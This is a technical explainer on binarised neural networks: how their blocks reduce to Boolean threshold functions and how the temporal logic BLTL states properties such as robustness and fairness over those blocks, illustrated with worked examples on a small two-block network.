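# Checking binarised neural networks against temporal-logic specifications over their blocks

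## Binarised networks, temporal logic and model checking

A binarised neural network (BNN) is a neural network whose weights and internal activations are all −1 or +1. Like any feed-forward network, it is made up of layers connected in sequence. Each unit multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds the products, and sends one number, its activation, to the next layer. Ordinary networks typically store each weight and activation as a 32-bit floating-point value. A BNN needs only one bit for each, which saves memory and power and also allows exact logical analysis of the network's internals. One form of this analysis uses temporal logic, a family of languages for describing how a system changes from step to step. Here, the steps are the successive blocks, or groups of layers, through which an input passes. An engineer writes the desired property as a formula, and an algorithm decides whether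 the network has it.

### Why engineers binarise networks

Courbariaux, Hubara and colleagues (2016), in *Binarized Neural Networks*, introduced a method for training deep networks with two-valued weights and activations. They binarise with the sign function, which returns +1 for zero or any positive number and −1 for any negative number. During training they keep a real-valued copy of every weight, because the weights change in steps too small for a single bit to record, but the finished network uses only the signs.

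Using one bit in place of 32 cuts storage and memory accesses by a factor of 32, and accesses typically use more energy than arithmetic does. It also simplifies the arithmetic. The product of two values from {−1, +1} is +1 if they agree and −1 if they differ. With −1 stored as 0 and +1 stored as 1, multiplication becomes XNOR, the logic gate that outputs 1 when its two inputs match. To add up n such products, a chip counts the matches, p, and computes 2p − n. For example, the inputs (+1, −1, +1) and the weights (+1, +1, +1) match in two positions, so the sum is 2·2 − 3 = 1, the same as 1 − 1 + 1. According to Courbariaux and colleagues, a 32-bit floating-point multiplier takes about 200 slices of logic on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure, while an XNOR gate takes one. Counting the matches still takes resources, as *A Survey on LUT-based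 Deep Neural Networks Implemented in FPGAs* (2025) points out, because the chip must accumulate all the XNOR results.

Some of the reported speed gains depend on the baseline. On a graphics processor, Courbariaux and colleagues' binary code ran a classifier for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, seven times faster than unoptimised code did. In a separate test of matrix multiplication, the binary code was 23 times faster than the unoptimised code and 3.4 times faster than cuBLAS, an optimised library. Accuracy held up well on small images. Their two networks misclassified 0.96 and 1.40 per cent of the MNIST test digits, compared with 0.94 per cent for the best full-precision result they list. The gap was wider on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, where the error rates were 10.15 and 11.40 per cent, compared with 7.62 per cent. Early binarised networks did poorly on larger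 datasets, according to *A Review of Recent Advances of Binary Neural Networks for Edge Computing* (2020).

BNNs therefore suit devices with little memory or power and a narrow task. Ren, Meyer and Zamani (2026), in *DBNN*, designed one for brain implants, where it assigns each recorded electrical spike to one of three neurons. They report a median accuracy of 98.7 per cent, a silicon area of 0.014 mm² and a power draw of 122 nanowatts. The area and power are estimates from circuit-design software, not measurements on a manufactured chip. Only the two hidden layers are binary. The inputs are 8-bit integers and the output layer uses fixed-point weights, because full binarisation would have reduced accuracy. The networks of 2016 also took non-binary inputs in their first layer. A purely Boolean description therefore fits the middle layers of many real BNNs better than the first and last layers.

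### Why two values make exact analysis possible

A vector of n bits has 2^n possible values. A block that turns one binary vector into another therefore computes a Boolean function, which is a finite table of inputs and outputs, even if the table is too long to write out. Questions about such functions are questions in propositional logic, and researchers have spent decades building programs to answer them. The best known are SAT solvers, which decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables of a Boolean formula makes it true.

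To check whether flipping at most two bits of a certain input can change the network's answer, an engineer writes one large formula that describes the network, the permitted flips and a changed answer. Any satisfying assignment the solver finds is a concrete counterexample. If the solver shows that none exists, no permitted flip changes the answer. *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (2017) presents an encoding of this kind that represents the network exactly, so any result about the formula also holds for the network. A SAT solver could in principle handle ordinary networks too, but *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (2020) explains that encoding floating-point or integer arithmetic is usually computationally demanding. For the same reason, that work also quantises the network's inputs.

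Another reason to analyse the binary network itself, instead of the full-precision network it may have come from, is that rounding can destroy a property. For example, a network that resists small changes to its input may stop doing so once its numbers have fewer bits.

The formula is exact, but it can still be very large. According to *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (2025), the formula for a network of only a few hundred neurons can easily reach millions of variables and clauses, which is a serious difficulty for current solvers. The main cause is the counting step, since every neuron adds a condition of the form "at least k of these bits match".

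### Finite words and the operators of LTLf

In the theory of computation, a word is a sequence of letters from a fixed alphabet, and the letters can be any objects. A finite word of length n has positions 0 to n − 1. In temporal logic, each letter is usually the set of facts that hold at one step. For example, a print job that waits for two steps and is then printed is represented by the three-letter word {waiting}, {waiting}, {printed}.

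Linear temporal logic on finite traces, or LTLf, is a language for describing such words, which are also called traces. It has the usual connectives "and", "or" and "not", plus temporal operators, which refer to later positions. The table shows the values of the four main temporal operators at step 0 of the print job.

| Formula | Reading | Value at step 0 |
|---|---|---|
| X waiting ("next") | The job is waiting at the next step | True, because of step 1 |
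| F printed ("eventually") | The job is printed now or at some later step | True, because of step 2 |
| G waiting ("always") | The job is waiting now and at every later step | False, because of step 2 |
| waiting U printed ("until") | The job is printed now or later, and is waiting at every step before that | True |

Of these operators, X and U are basic. The formula X φ is true at position i if i is not the last position and φ is true at i + 1. The formula φ U ψ is true at i if ψ is true at some position j ≥ i in the word and φ is true at every position from i up to but not including j. The other operators are abbreviations. F φ stands for "true U φ", and G φ stands for "not F not φ". A word satisfies a formula if the formula is true at position 0.

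De Giacomo and Vardi (2013) introduced the name LTLf in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, though they credit the finite-trace variant to earlier papers. (Their informal explanation of "until" swaps the two formulas, but their formal clause agrees with the one above.) The parent logic, LTL, dates from 1977 and is defined over infinite sequences. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2014), in *LTLf Satisfiability Checking*, trace it to the verification of reactive systems that do not terminate. Plans and business processes do terminate, and people working on them were already using LTL notation for finite sequences, often without considering how the end of the sequence affects a formula's meaning.

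Several temporal operators behave differently on a finite sequence than on an infinite one. At the last position, X φ is false whatever φ is, because there is no next position. "Not X printed" is therefore true there, while "X not printed" is false. (A second operator, weak next, counts as true at the end.) G ("always") means "from here to the last position". On an infinite sequence, G F φ means that φ recurs forever. On a finite one, it means only that φ holds at the last position, because F φ ("eventually φ") is true there only if φ is, and if φ is true there, F φ is true everywhere. F G φ reduces to the same condition. Less direct nesting does not reduce in this way. For example, G(φ → F ψ) still means "whenever φ holds, ψ holds then or later".

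LTLf also cannot express some simple patterns. De Giacomo and Vardi give the example of even length, since no LTLf formula is true of exactly the words with an even number of letters.

A finite automaton can express that pattern and is also the standard machine for evaluating LTLf formulas. A deterministic finite automaton has an alphabet, a finite set of states, an initial state, a transition function that gives the next state for each state and letter, and a set of accepting states. It processes a word one letter at a time and accepts the word if it finishes in an accepting state. Three states are enough for "waiting U printed". The automaton starts in *open*. A letter that contains "printed" moves it to *satisfied*; a letter with "waiting" alone leaves it in *open*; a letter with neither moves it to *failed*. It never leaves *satisfied* or *failed*, and only *satisfied* is accepting. On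 the print job, it stays in *open* for two letters, moves to *satisfied* on the third, and accepts. As *Mimicking Behaviors in Separated Domains* (2022) recalls, every LTLf formula has a deterministic finite automaton that accepts exactly the words that satisfy it.

### Model checking, testing and synthesis

Model checking is the task of deciding whether a given system satisfies a given formula.

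Testing also begins with a finished system, but the tester runs it on chosen inputs and checks the outputs. One bad output proves a fault, but good outputs don't establish that the system is correct on untested inputs, which for a neural network are nearly all of them. A network with 100 input bits has about 1.3 × 10^30 possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take about forty trillion years. A model checker works from the definition of the system and can in principle settle a claim about every input. Whether it does so in practice depends on the formula. If the formula mentions only ten particular inputs, the verdict covers only those ten, which is no more than ten tests would give.

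Synthesis takes only a formula and finds a system that satisfies it. De Giacomo, in *Logic, Automata, and Games in Linear Temporal Logics on Finite Traces*, quotes Vardi's description of synthesis as the mechanical translation of a specification into a program known to meet it. The program needs no separate check, at least if nothing alters it afterwards.

Model checking and synthesis can differ greatly in computational complexity. Model checking for LTLf is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem solvable with memory polynomial in the size of the input. De Giacomo and Vardi add that any exponential growth comes from the formula, not the system being checked. In *Synthesis for LTL and LDL on Finite Traces*, De Giacomo and Vardi (2015) report that synthesis is 2EXPTIME-complete, so its running time can grow as an exponential of an exponential.

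Neither result transfers directly to BNNs. The model-checking result concerns systems with many possible runs, whereas a network with fixed blocks has only one sequence of blocks to check. The synthesis result concerns a program that must meet its specification whatever its environment does, but a search for a network involves no such environment. That search is closer to satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether any word makes a formula true. Satisfiability is PSPACE-complete for plain LTLf, and *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (2026) notes that it drops to NP-complete, like SAT, when the word's length is bounded.

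### Blocks as letters

Tao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *An Automata-Theoretic Approach to Synthesizing Binarized Neural Networks*, proposed connecting these subjects by treating a BNN as a finite word. A BNN with n blocks is a sequence of Boolean functions f_0, f_1, …, f_(n−1), and each function is one letter of the word. The position of a block represents time, so X means "at the next block", F means "at this block or a later one", and G means "at this block and every later one". For example, take the statement "this block returns the vector a unchanged", in a network whose blocks all have the same width. With G in front, the statement is true of the network if every block returns a unchanged. With F in front, it is true if at least one block does, and with X in front, it is true if there is a second block and that block does.

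Time here means only depth inside the network. A formula that begins with G covers all the blocks, but not all future uses of the network or a series of inputs. The finite version of the logic is the natural choice because a feed-forward network has a last block.

LTLf is not quite sufficient. Its letters are sets of facts, and a formula can directly test whether a fact belongs to the set. A block function is not a set of facts, so the logic needs a way to apply the function to a vector and compare the result with another vector. Tao and colleagues added this to LTLf and named the extended logic BLTL. Three of them had already examined networks with real-valued activations from a model-checking perspective in 2020. BLTL also stands for bounded linear temporal logic, an unrelated language whose operators carry time limits such as "within ten seconds".

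Tao and colleagues define the BLTL model-checking problem in one sentence, as deciding whether a given BNN satisfies a given formula. They focus mainly on synthesis, constructing networks with specified properties rather than verifying existing ones, and their tool and experiments serve that purpose. Anyone checking an existing network can use their definitions and theorems, but their experiments do not measure how well BLTL model checking performs on trained networks.

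## Turning a trained network into a sequence of Boolean functions

A trained network is stored as weights and other numbers, most of them real. To treat the network as a word, we must compute its letters, which are Boolean functions, from these numbers. We convert the network one neuron at a time. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) prove in *Precise Quantitative Analysis of Binarized Neural Networks* that, in exact arithmetic, the converted network gives the same answer as the original on every binary input.

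### The three layers of a block

An internal block consists of a linear layer, a batch normalisation layer and a sign layer. A neuron in the block has m inputs x_1, …, x_m, each −1 or +1.

The linear layer multiplies each input by a weight w_i, also −1 or +1, and adds the products to get a sum s. It then adds a real number c, the bias. Batch normalisation subtracts a mean μ, divides by a standard deviation σ, multiplies by a scale α and adds a shift β. Its purpose is to keep values in a steady range during training, and once training ends all four numbers are constants. The result is

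z = α(s + c − μ)/σ + β.

The sign layer outputs +1 if z ≥ 0 and −1 otherwise. Training code often puts a "hard tanh" layer before it, but Narodytska, Zhang and colleagues (2020) note in *In Search for a SAT-Friendly Binarized Neural Network Architecture* that this layer is redundant in the finished network.

*Formal verification for quantized neural networks* (Kovásznai, Kiss and Mlinkó, 2023) gives Python code for reading these numbers from a model saved with Keras, a common machine-learning library. The saved file holds the real-valued training copy of the weights, so the code has to round them after loading. The file also holds the variance, while the formula needs the standard deviation. The letter γ can cause confusion because it stands for the scale in some papers and the shift in others.

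### Folding the parameters into one integer

The sign layer keeps only whether z is at least zero. This condition reduces to comparing a count with a whole number.

Suppose first that α is positive. Then z ≥ 0 holds exactly when s ≥ τ, where

τ = μ − c − βσ/α.

Let p be the number of inputs that agree with their weights. By the same counting rule as in XNOR hardware, s = 2p − m, so the condition becomes p ≥ (m + τ)/2. Since p is a whole number, rounding the right-hand side up changes nothing. The neuron outputs +1 exactly when

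p ≥ θ, with θ = ⌈(m + τ)/2⌉.

If α is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality, and the neuron outputs +1 when s ≤ τ. Since there are m − p disagreements, this condition is equivalent to m − p ≥ ⌈(m − τ)/2⌉. Flipping the sign of all the neuron's weights turns disagreements into agreements, so the condition again has the form "at least θ agreements", with θ = ⌈(m − τ)/2⌉. If α is zero, the inputs have no effect, and the output is +1 if β ≥ 0 and −1 otherwise.

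In an example block from Narodytska and colleagues, the first neuron has weights (+1, −1, +1), no bias, α = 0.1, μ = 1, σ = 1 and β = 0.1. Here τ = 1 − 0 − 1 = 0 and θ = ⌈3/2⌉ = 2, so the neuron outputs +1 when at least two of its three inputs agree with their weights. The second neuron has weights (−1, −1, +1), μ = −1 and β = 0.2, with the other parameters unchanged. This gives τ = −3 and θ = 0, so the neuron outputs +1 for every input. The general formula printed in the same paper subtracts the number of negative weights where the derivation requires adding it, which would give the first neuron a threshold of 0 instead of 2.

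For fixed weights, a neuron can behave in only 2m + 2 different ways. Two are constant, always +1 and never +1. Another m require at least k agreements to output +1, for k from 1 to m, and the last m, which need a negative α, require at least k disagreements. Many combinations of real parameters therefore produce the same neuron, which is why chip designers fold the parameters into a threshold. In *FINN* (2016), a framework for running BNNs on FPGAs, batch normalisation followed by a sign used 2 arithmetic units, 55 flip-flops and 40 lookup tables per neuron, according to the design software, while the equivalent threshold used 6 lookup tables.

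### Recoding −1 and +1 as 0 and 1

The last step replaces −1 by 0 and leaves +1 as 1. This doesn't change which inputs agree with their weights. An input with weight +1 agrees if its bit is 1, and an input with weight −1 agrees if its bit is 0. Each neuron is now a Boolean function of the form "at least θ of these m statements are true", where each statement is either x_i or NOT x_i. Solver encodings start from this form. A block with r neurons consists of r such functions applied to the same input.

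The recoding has to come after the folding. Networks that use 0 and 1 as activations from the start, such as those in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, need a different formula. Their sum is p − N, where N is the number of negative weights, so the threshold is ⌈τ⌉ + N. The two formulas are easy to confuse, and using the wrong one can change the function. For example, with weights (+1, +1), τ = 1 and activations −1 and +1, the threshold is ⌈3/2⌉ = 2 and the neuron computes AND. With activations 0 and 1, the threshold is 1 and the neuron computes OR. *FracBNN* (2020) could lead to a related mistake, because its formula for a binary layer equates the sum with the count of agreements, p, and omits the conversion to 2p − m.

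### A network with two blocks

The following network is small enough to check by hand. Both blocks take two bits and return two bits. Every neuron has α = σ = 1 and μ = c = 0, so τ = −β.

| Neuron | Weights | β | θ | Boolean function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block 0, first | (+1, +1) | −1 | 2 | x1 AND x2 |
| Block 0, second | (+1, +1) | +1 | 1 | x1 OR x2 |
| Block 1, first | (+1, −1) | −1 | 2 | x1 AND NOT x2 |
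| Block 1, second | (−1, +1) | −1 | 2 | NOT x1 AND x2 |

Training could also have produced the AND neuron with weights (−1, −1), α = −1 and β = −1. Then τ = −1, and the neuron needs ⌈(2 + 1)/2⌉ = 2 disagreements. Flipping the weights gives (+1, +1) with θ = 2, as in the first row.

The next table shows the result of applying f_0 alone, f_1 alone, and the whole network (f_0 followed by f_1) to each vector on the left.

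| Vector | f_0 | f_1 | Whole network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 00 | 00 | 00 |
| 01 | 01 | 01 | 01 |
| 10 | 01 | 10 | 01 |
| 11 | 11 | 00 | 00 |

On input 10, one bit agrees with the weights (+1, +1). That is too few for AND but enough for OR, so block 0 returns 01. In block 1, the vector 01 agrees with (+1, −1) in no positions and with (−1, +1) in both, so the output is 01.

The second output bit of the network is XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input bit is 1. No single neuron of this kind can compute XOR, so the network needs two blocks. The first output bit is always 0 because the first neuron of block 1 outputs 1 only on the vector 10, which block 0 never returns. The word f_0, f_1 therefore includes information that is missing from the network's input-output table, namely how block 1 would treat vectors that never reach it.

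### Where to cut, and what to do about widths

The natural place to cut the network is after each sign layer. Inside a block, the linear layer produces integers or reals and batch normalisation produces reals, so a piece that ended there would not be a Boolean function. Goyal and Dutta (2026), in *Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, describe BNNs as having binary activations and "in many cases" binary weights. A block with real-valued weights would still be a Boolean function, because only the activations at the cuts need to be binary, but its neurons would no longer reduce to counting.

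An engineer could also divide the network into fewer blocks. Two consecutive blocks together compute a Boolean function, so the small network could be a word of one letter, the composition of f_0 and f_1. Its input-output behaviour would be the same, but some temporal statements would change truth value. For example, "Some block returns 11 unchanged" is true of the two-letter word, because f_0 does so, but false of the one-letter word, because the whole network sends 11 to 00. Tao and colleagues fix the division by giving every internal block exactly three layers, and a result about blocks is meaningful only relative to that convention.

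Blocks often differ in width. One of the networks that Tao and colleagues train has the architecture 100-32-10. Block 0 maps 100 bits to 32, and block 1 maps those 32 to one value for each of ten labels. Only block 0 can take a 100-bit vector a as input, so "every block returns a unchanged" has no meaning here. Tao and colleagues assume that widths are compatible, so whoever writes a formula must make sure that they are. Padding every vector with zeros to 100 bits would make all such statements well formed, though not necessarily useful. A padded block 1 would ignore 68 of its input bits and fill the last 90 places of its output with zeros, so it could never return a vector unchanged if the vector had a 1 in any of those places.

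The first block needs binary inputs, but most data are not binary. Tao and colleagues shrink the MNIST digits from 28 × 28 pixels to 10 × 10 and reduce each pixel to one bit, which gives 100 bits. For UCI Adult, a dataset for predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, they turn 14 attributes into 66 bits. Kovásznai and colleagues instead put an extra block in front of the network to normalise the greyscale values and round them to a few levels.

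*Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* uses a finer method, which rounds each pixel to a multiple of a fixed step and represents the resulting level in unary. With a step of 0.1, a pixel between 0 and 1 has eleven levels, which need ten bits. Level 3, for example, is three 1s followed by seven 0s. The bits add up to the level, so a neuron in the first block still compares a count with a threshold. The network with this step classified 97.14 per cent of MNIST test digits correctly, compared with 95.2 per cent for an earlier network of the same architecture with one bit per pixel, though the two also differed in training. The finer method increases the first letter from 784 input bits to 7,840, and most settings of those bits represent no image. Whichever method the engineer chooses, the check covers only what happens after this preprocessing.

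### The output block

The last block of a classifier has no sign layer. It computes a real score for each label, and the network outputs the label with the largest score. Tao and colleagues mention this and still encode the network as Boolean functions, "ignoring the slight difference in the output block". But they count it as a block, so it is one of only two letters in the 100-32-10 network and in three of their five other baseline networks.

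The difference matters for properties such as local robustness, which means that all inputs close to a given input receive the same class. Tao and colleagues write local robustness as an equation between two outputs of the network, and whether the equation expresses the property depends on what the output is. For example, an output block could have five input bits, two labels, no biases, and weights (+1, +1, +1, +1, +1) for label A and (+1, +1, +1, −1, −1) for label B.

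| Input to the output block | Scores (A, B) | Signs of the scores, as bits | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11111 | (5, 1) | 11 | A |
| 01111 | (3, −1) | 10 | A |
| 11100 | (1, 5) | 11 | B |

The first two inputs receive the same label, but their scores and signs differ. The equation is therefore too strict whether the output is the vector of scores or the vector of signs, because a checker would report a violation although the class has not changed. With the vector of signs, which is what an internal block would output, the equation can also be too lenient. The first and third inputs have equal sign vectors but different labels, so a checker would miss a real change of class.

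Zhang and colleagues solve this by making the label itself the output. Their output block returns one bit per label, with a 1 for the winning label and 0 for the others. If several labels tie for the largest score, the first of them wins. Two outputs are then equal exactly when their labels are. This function is Boolean, and it reduces to counting just as an internal neuron does. Two labels can be compared by subtracting one score from the other. Inputs on which the two labels have the same weight cancel out, and the rest form a count. In the example, only the last two inputs remain, and label A wins when at least one of them is 1. With ten labels there are 90 such comparisons, nine for each label, and a label's bit is 1 if the label wins all nine.

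The combined function replaces the output block as the last letter, so the word keeps its length. The formula can no longer refer to the size of the scores, for instance the margin between the two highest.

If the output layer has its own batch normalisation with a separate scale for each label, the remaining inputs no longer carry equal weight in a comparison, so counting them is not enough. *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* avoids this by sharing one scale across all labels. On CIFAR-10, a small network trained this way reached 55.22 per cent accuracy, compared with 54.74 per cent with separate scales and 52.04 per cent with no normalisation in the last layer.

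In the two-block network above, block 1 ends in a sign layer, so its output is two bits. If it were an output block with the same weights and no biases, both scores would be 0 on the vectors 00 and 11, and the tie would go to the first label. The block would then return 10 on those two vectors, whereas f_1 returns 00, so it would be a different letter.

### An alphabet too large to list

An LTLf alphabet built from two facts has four letters, since each fact is either present or absent. An alphabet of block functions is far larger. There are 4^4 = 256 functions from two bits to two bits, since each of the four inputs can map to any of four outputs. In general, there are 2^(r·2^m) functions from m bits to r bits, so the number grows doubly exponentially with m. There are 16,777,216 functions from three bits to three bits and about 1.8 × 10^19 from four bits to four. For 100 bits to 32, the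 number of functions has about 10^31 digits.

Only some of these functions can occur as blocks of a real network. With two inputs and weights of −1 and +1, a neuron can compute 10 of the 16 possible functions, namely the two constants, the four that are 1 on exactly one input, and the four that are 0 on exactly one. A block of two such neurons can therefore compute 100 of the 256 possible functions. These exclude the identity, because a neuron can copy one input only if the other has weight 0. Narodytska et al. and Kovásznai et al. also allow zero weights, which raises the count to 14 functions per neuron and 196 per block, including the identity, though a single neuron still cannot compute XOR.

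Even one letter can be too long to write out as a truth table, which has 2^100 rows for a block with 100 input bits. The folded description of the first block of the 100-32-10 network is much shorter, with 3,200 weights and 32 thresholds, and a program can apply it to any given vector with 3,200 single-bit comparisons and 32 counts. A checker therefore evaluates letters on particular vectors. An ordinary automaton's transition table, with an entry for each state and letter, is impractical here. The transition rule in Tao and colleagues' automaton takes the block function as an argument and applies it to the vectors named in the formula.

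## Writing a specification over blocks

Tao and colleagues' extension of LTLf, BLTL, has two layers, terms and formulas. Terms stand for binary vectors. Formulas compare terms and combine the comparisons, and each formula is true or false of a network at a given position. Before writing either, the engineer chooses a signature, Σ, the set of vectors and Boolean functions that formulas may name.

### Terms

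The grammar of terms is

t ::= b | f(t) | ▷^k t

where each vertical bar means "or". A term is a vector b from the signature, a function f from the signature applied to a term, or k placeholders applied to a term. Each placeholder ▷ stands for one block of whatever network the formula describes. ▷t is short for ▷^1 t, and ▷^0 t is just t.

The value of a term depends on the network and on a position i. A constant b has the value b at every position. To evaluate f(t), we apply f to the value of t. To evaluate ▷^k b, we pass b through the k consecutive blocks f_i, f_(i+1), …, f_(i+k−1), in order. If a term contains placeholders, any placeholders outside it continue from the next block, so ▷(▷b) has the same value as ▷²b.

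In the two-block network, f_0 changes only the vector 10, which it sends to 01, and f_1 changes only 11, which it sends to 00. The table also uses a fixed function g, which swaps the two bits.

| Term | Value at position 0 | Value at position 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 11 | 11 |
| g(10) | 01 | 01 |
| ▷11 | 11 | 00 |
| ▷10 | 01 | 10 |
| g(▷10) | 10 | 01 |
| ▷²11 | 00 | 00 |
| ▷²10 | 01 | 10 |

At position 1, the last two terms need two blocks, but only one is left. BLTL uses the identity function in place of the missing block.

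### Formulas

The grammar of formulas is

ψ ::= ⊤ | t ~ t | ¬ψ | ψ ∨ ψ | X ψ | ψ U ψ

where ⊤ is the formula that is always true and ~ is one of =, ≤, ≥, < and >. A comparison of two terms is called an atomic constraint. Both vectors must have the same width, and the comparison holds if it holds for every pair of corresponding bits. For example, 01 ≤ 11 is true, but 01 ≤ 10 and 10 ≤ 01 are both false. Strict comparison is rarely useful, because t_1 < t_2 requires t_1 to be all zeros and t_2 to be all ones.

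Here ≤ compares vectors bit by bit, so neither 01 ≤ 10 nor 10 ≤ 01 holds, although 01 (one) comes before 10 (two) when the vectors are read as binary numbers. The difference matters in practice because Tao and colleagues translate atomic constraints into integer comparisons when they pass them to a solver. The two orders give the same result for = but not always for ≤. Bitwise comparison also means that "not ≤" is different from ">".

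We write N, i ⊨ ψ for "ψ is true of the network N at position i", and n for the number of blocks. The definition has one clause for each form of formula.

- N, i ⊨ ⊤ always holds.
- N, i ⊨ t_1 ~ t_2 if the values of the two terms at position i satisfy the comparison.
- N, i ⊨ ¬ψ if ψ is not true at i.
- N, i ⊨ ψ_1 ∨ ψ_2 if at least one of the two formulas is true at i. (The printed clause names ψ_1 twice, an obvious misprint.)
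- X ψ and ψ_1 U ψ_2 have the same clauses as in LTLf. X ψ requires i < n − 1, and U looks for ψ_2 only at positions j with i ≤ j < n.

A network satisfies a formula if the formula is true at position 0. As in LTLf, "and", "implies", F and G are abbreviations. So are weak next, X̄ ψ, defined as ¬X ¬ψ, and release, ψ_1 R ψ_2, defined as ¬(¬ψ_1 U ¬ψ_2). Release requires ψ_2 to hold up to and including the first position where ψ_1 holds, or to the end of the word if ψ_1 never holds.

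| Formula | Position 0 | Position 1 | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| ▷11 = 11 | True | False | f_0 returns 11, f_1 returns 00 |
| ▷11 ≤ 01 | False | True | 11 ≤ 01 fails in the first bit, 00 ≤ 01 holds in both |
| ¬(▷11 = 11) | False | True | Negation reverses the values of ▷11 = 11 |
| (▷11 = 11) ∨ (▷10 = 10) | True | True | f_0 returns 11 unchanged, f_1 returns 10 unchanged |
| X(▷10 = 10) | True | False | f_1 returns 10, and nothing follows position 1 |
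| X̄(▷11 = 11) | False | True | f_1 returns 00, and nothing follows position 1 |
| (▷11 = 11) U (▷10 = 10) | True | True | ▷10 = 10 holds at position 1, and ▷11 = 11 holds before it |
| (▷10 = 01) R (▷11 = 11) | True | False | Both sides hold at position 0, which ends the obligation; ▷11 = 11 fails at position 1 |

Quantifiers are abbreviations too. The formula ∀x ∈ B^k. ψ, where B^k is the set of k-bit vectors, stands for a conjunction that contains, for each k-bit vector in the signature, a copy of ψ with that vector in place of x. The formula ∃x ∈ B^k. ψ stands for ¬∀x ∈ B^k. ¬ψ. Whether a quantified formula is true can therefore depend on the signature. On the two-block network, ∀x ∈ B². ▷x = x is false if the signature contains all four two-bit vectors, because f_0 changes 10. The same formula is true if 10 is not in the signature. If the signature has no two-bit vectors, the conjunction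 is empty and the formula is true of every network. If the signature contained every input of a realistic width, the conjunction would be far too long to write out.

### Pushing a vector and moving the position

Placeholders and X both refer to later blocks. A placeholder pushes a vector through a block without moving the position, whereas X moves the position and leaves every vector unchanged.

In the two-block network, ▷²10 = 01 is true at position 0, because block 0 turns 10 into 01 and block 1 leaves 01 unchanged. The formula X(▷10 = 01) is not equivalent. It is false at position 0, because X moves to position 1, where ▷10 is the result of applying block 1 to 10, and block 1 returns 10.

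A constant at position i goes directly into block i without passing through the earlier blocks. For example, X(▷10 = 10) is true of the function f_1, even though block 0 never returns 10, so block 1 never receives that vector for any network input.

To describe what the network does on a real input u, the engineer stays at position 0 and uses placeholders. There, ▷^i u is the vector that block i receives when u enters the network, and ▷^(i+1) u is the vector that block i returns. "On input 10, block 1 returns what it receives" is written ▷²10 = ▷10, which is true because both sides are 01.

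This limits G's usefulness for following an activation. Suppose e_1 is a fixed function that extracts the first bit of a vector, and an engineer wants to state that no block returns a vector starting with 1 when the network's input is 10. This is true of the two-block network, because both blocks return 01. But G(e_1(▷10) = 0) is false, because under G every block receives 10 as its input, and block 1 returns 10 unchanged. The correct formula has one conjunct per block: e_1(▷10) = 0 ∧ e_1(▷²10) = 0. Unlike a formula with G, it gets longer as the network gets deeper.

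A quantifier can carry an activation from one position to the next. In the formula ∃x ∈ B². (x = ▷10 ∧ X(▷x = x)), x is the output of block 0 and then the input to block 1. The formula is true on the two-block network with x = 01, provided 01 is in the signature. Each further step needs another variable, so G still cannot follow an activation through an arbitrary number of blocks.

One formula in the Tao and colleagues preprint mixes both kinds of movement:

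X((▷a = ▷b) ∧ X(a = c)) ∨ (▷a ≤ b).

The left half requires block 1 to return the same vector for a and b, and a to equal c. Since a = c has no placeholder, its truth value is the same at every position, so the X in front of it adds only the requirement that a third block exists. The left half is therefore false in a two-block network, and the truth of the whole formula depends on whether block 0 maps a to a vector that is at most b. It does when a = 10 and b = 01, so the formula is true of the example network.

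### Beyond the last block

Tao and colleagues define f_i as the identity function whenever i ≥ n, so a vector that has passed through the last block does not change, however many placeholders remain. For example, in the two-block network at position 0, ▷²11, ▷³11 and ▷^50 11 all equal 00.

This gives every term a value at every position, as long as the widths fit. It also lets an engineer write one formula about the outputs of networks of different depths, because ▷^10 u is the output on input u for any network with at most ten blocks. But a mistake in the exponent can go unnoticed. In a two-block network, ▷³u = ▷²u is true for every u, regardless of what the blocks compute.

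The same thing can happen inside a temporal formula. F(▷²11 = ▷11) is true of any network whose last block accepts the vector 11 as input, even if no block receives the previous block's output on 11 and leaves it unchanged. In the example network, the constraint fails at position 0, where ▷²11 is 00 and ▷11 is 11, but holds at position 1, because the "next block" there is the identity. Adding X ⊤, which is true only where there is a next position, excludes this case, so F(X ⊤ ∧ ▷²11 = ▷11) is false of the example network.

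The temporal operators themselves do not range over the added identities. The clause for U restricts j to positions below n, and F and G inherit this restriction. Without this restriction, "some block leaves every vector unchanged" would be true of every network.

### Robustness and fairness

Local robustness around an input u allows up to ε bits of u to change. Tao and colleagues write it as

∀x ∈ B^m. ∑_i (x[i] ⊕ u[i]) ≤ ε → N(x) = N(u)

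where m is the width of the input, x[i] is bit i of x, and ⊕ is XOR, so the sum counts the bits in which x and u differ.

Strictly speaking, this formula goes beyond the BLTL grammar. N(x) stands for the network's output, which is ▷^n x at position 0, the form used in the experiments. BLTL also has no addition, but the specification doesn't need it. Expanding the quantifier makes x a known vector in each conjunct, so the engineer can count in advance the bits where x and u differ. Only the vectors that differ from u in at most ε bits contribute a constraint, ▷^n x = ▷^n u.

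For the two-block network with u = 01 and ε = 1, the vectors to compare with u are 00 and 11. The network returns 01 for u and 00 for both others, so it is not robust around 01. It isn't robust around any other input either, because its second output bit is the XOR of the two input bits, which changes whenever one of them changes. For a classifier, the equation expresses robustness only if the last letter returns the label, as Zhang and colleagues' output block does.

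Individual fairness compares pairs of inputs. Suppose an input consists of several attributes, each occupying its own segment of bits, and e_i is the function that extracts attribute i. If attribute s is the sensitive one, the formula is

∀a, b ∈ B^m. (¬(e_s(a) = e_s(b)) ∧ ∀i ≠ s. e_i(a) = e_i(b)) → N(a) = N(b).

The inner "∀i" ranges over the attributes and is shorthand for an ordinary conjunction, since BLTL's quantifiers range only over vectors. In the two-block network, let the first input bit be the sensitive attribute and the second the only other attribute. The inputs 00 and 10 differ only in the sensitive bit, but their outputs are 00 and 01, so the network is unfair. A weaker formula, with the conclusion e_1(▷²a) = e_1(▷²b), compares only the first output bit and is true because that bit is always 0.

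In practice, Tao and colleagues pick particular inputs, change the sensitive attribute in each, and write one equation N(b) = N(b′) for each pair.

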